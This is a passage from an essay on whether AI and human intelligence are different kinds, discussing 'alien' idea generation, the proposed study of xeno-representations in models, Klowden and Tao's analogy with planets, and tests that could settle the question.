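The method produced more varied ideas than Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did when researchers asked them for new combinations, and human experts rated its ideas about as highly as those of the strongest competitor. The researchers then repeated the exercise using only data from before 2025. The method selected under 1 per cent of the possible combinations, and these appeared in 2025 papers at 35.9 times the rate expected by chance. When the test was limited to strictly new combinations, with extra weight given to neglected ones, the rate was 3.24 times that expected by chance.

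The second number is still better than chance, and it matters more here because it leaves out combinations that earlier papers had already used. But in both tests, an idea counted as a success if researchers went on to publish it, so every success was an idea that people could have. Artiles and colleagues use "alien" to mean unlikely to occur to researchers in a field, and they say that such ideas may look obvious in hindsight.

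The paper also gives a reason to doubt that language models naturally think of alien ideas. When asked for something new, they tend to recombine popular parts of the literature. Training on human text seems to draw them towards what people already think, and the team had to build a separate system to push them away from it.

### Concepts that people may lack

Pierucci and colleagues propose a stronger possibility, that a model might use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, even after someone points them out. They call such distinctions xeno-representations, from the Greek for "foreign", and the study of them xeno-interpretability.

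In a hypothetical example, a pattern inside a model becomes active for a deceptive promise, a piece of music that avoids its expected ending, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late branch that changes a computer program's result. A person might say that all four overturn an expectation, but the model's grouping could be more exact than that, and there might be no human word for it.

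Part of their case is mathematical. A network with N possible internal states has 2^N ways of dividing them into two groups. With only 300 states, it would have more divisions than there are atoms in the observable universe, and people could never describe more than a tiny share of them. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a division can exist without the network using it, and they leave open whether any trained model has a xeno-representation. The same counting applies to the states of a human brain, so it can't by itself show that machines are more alien to us than we are to ourselves.

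In the proposed test, researchers would find a pattern that recurs in many contexts, change it, and check that this affects the model's behaviour more specifically than a random change of the same size. They would then try to describe what the pattern stands for. If its effects were stable but every description failed, the pattern would be a candidate.

Researchers may have missed such patterns because of how they search. Most start with a human concept, such as deception, and look for it inside the model, so they are bound to find mainly familiar things. This is a fair criticism of the evidence for shared structure, but it doesn't show that models contain anything less familiar.

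People who can't describe a pattern may still be able to learn it. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, but English speakers can see the difference and learn the Russian words. To show that people can't learn a distinction, researchers would have to try to teach it, as the AlphaZero team did.

### Klowden and Tao's comparison with planets

Klowden and Tao reject the view that human thought has a quality no machine could ever share, because people who hold it may have to keep shortening the list of things only humans can do. They also reject the view that machines will soon make human thought pointless. Chess engines have been better than every grandmaster for decades, yet people still play chess and use the engines to explore new ideas.

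Klowden and Tao compare the present situation to the Copernican revolution. Astronomers once put the Earth at the centre of the universe and then learned that it was one planet among many, though people can still care most about their own planet. Similarly, human and artificial intelligence could belong to one category, with many differences and neither at the centre.

The comparison with planets fits the evidence on the pattern of abilities well. Planets can be measured in the same units, but they have no natural overall ranking. Jupiter has 318 times the Earth's mass, Venus is the hottest planet, and the Earth is the densest. Still, a member of a category doesn't have to lead in anything. Machines might one day be better than people at every mental task, and both would still be kinds of intelligence. The comparison therefore doesn't establish whether Altman's claim is true.

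It may also make machines sound too independent of us. Developers train language models on human writing, so a better comparison may be the Moon, which probably formed from the debris of a collision with the early Earth.

If Klowden and Tao are right, the people who study intelligence would be the ones with a new paradigm in Kuhn's sense. The word "intelligence" would come to cover a different set of things, as "planet" did after Copernicus, and researchers would no longer treat human intelligence as the standard for other kinds.

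### Findings that would favour each side

| Claim | Would favour a different kind | Would favour the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Absurd failures persist beside great successes as models improve, especially on tasks nobody trained them for | Such failures disappear together as general ability rises |
| Process | Models keep using unfamiliar methods even under human-like limits on data and computing | Networks that never saw human data keep developing human concepts |
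| Reach | Several models rely on a concept that experts can't learn after long and careful teaching | Experts learn the machine concepts that researchers isolate, including the hardest |

There is currently strong evidence for a different pattern, mixed evidence on process, and no confirmed case of an idea beyond human reach. A better version of the AlphaZero experiment would help test whether such ideas exist. Researchers could drop the teachability filter, include concepts from mathematics or biology, give experts months to learn them, and have a second group practise without the machine's explanations.

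Even then, success would be more conclusive than failure. If the experts learned a concept, that would show people can learn it. Failure might mean that the concept is beyond people, or only that it was explained poorly and a better teacher could still succeed.
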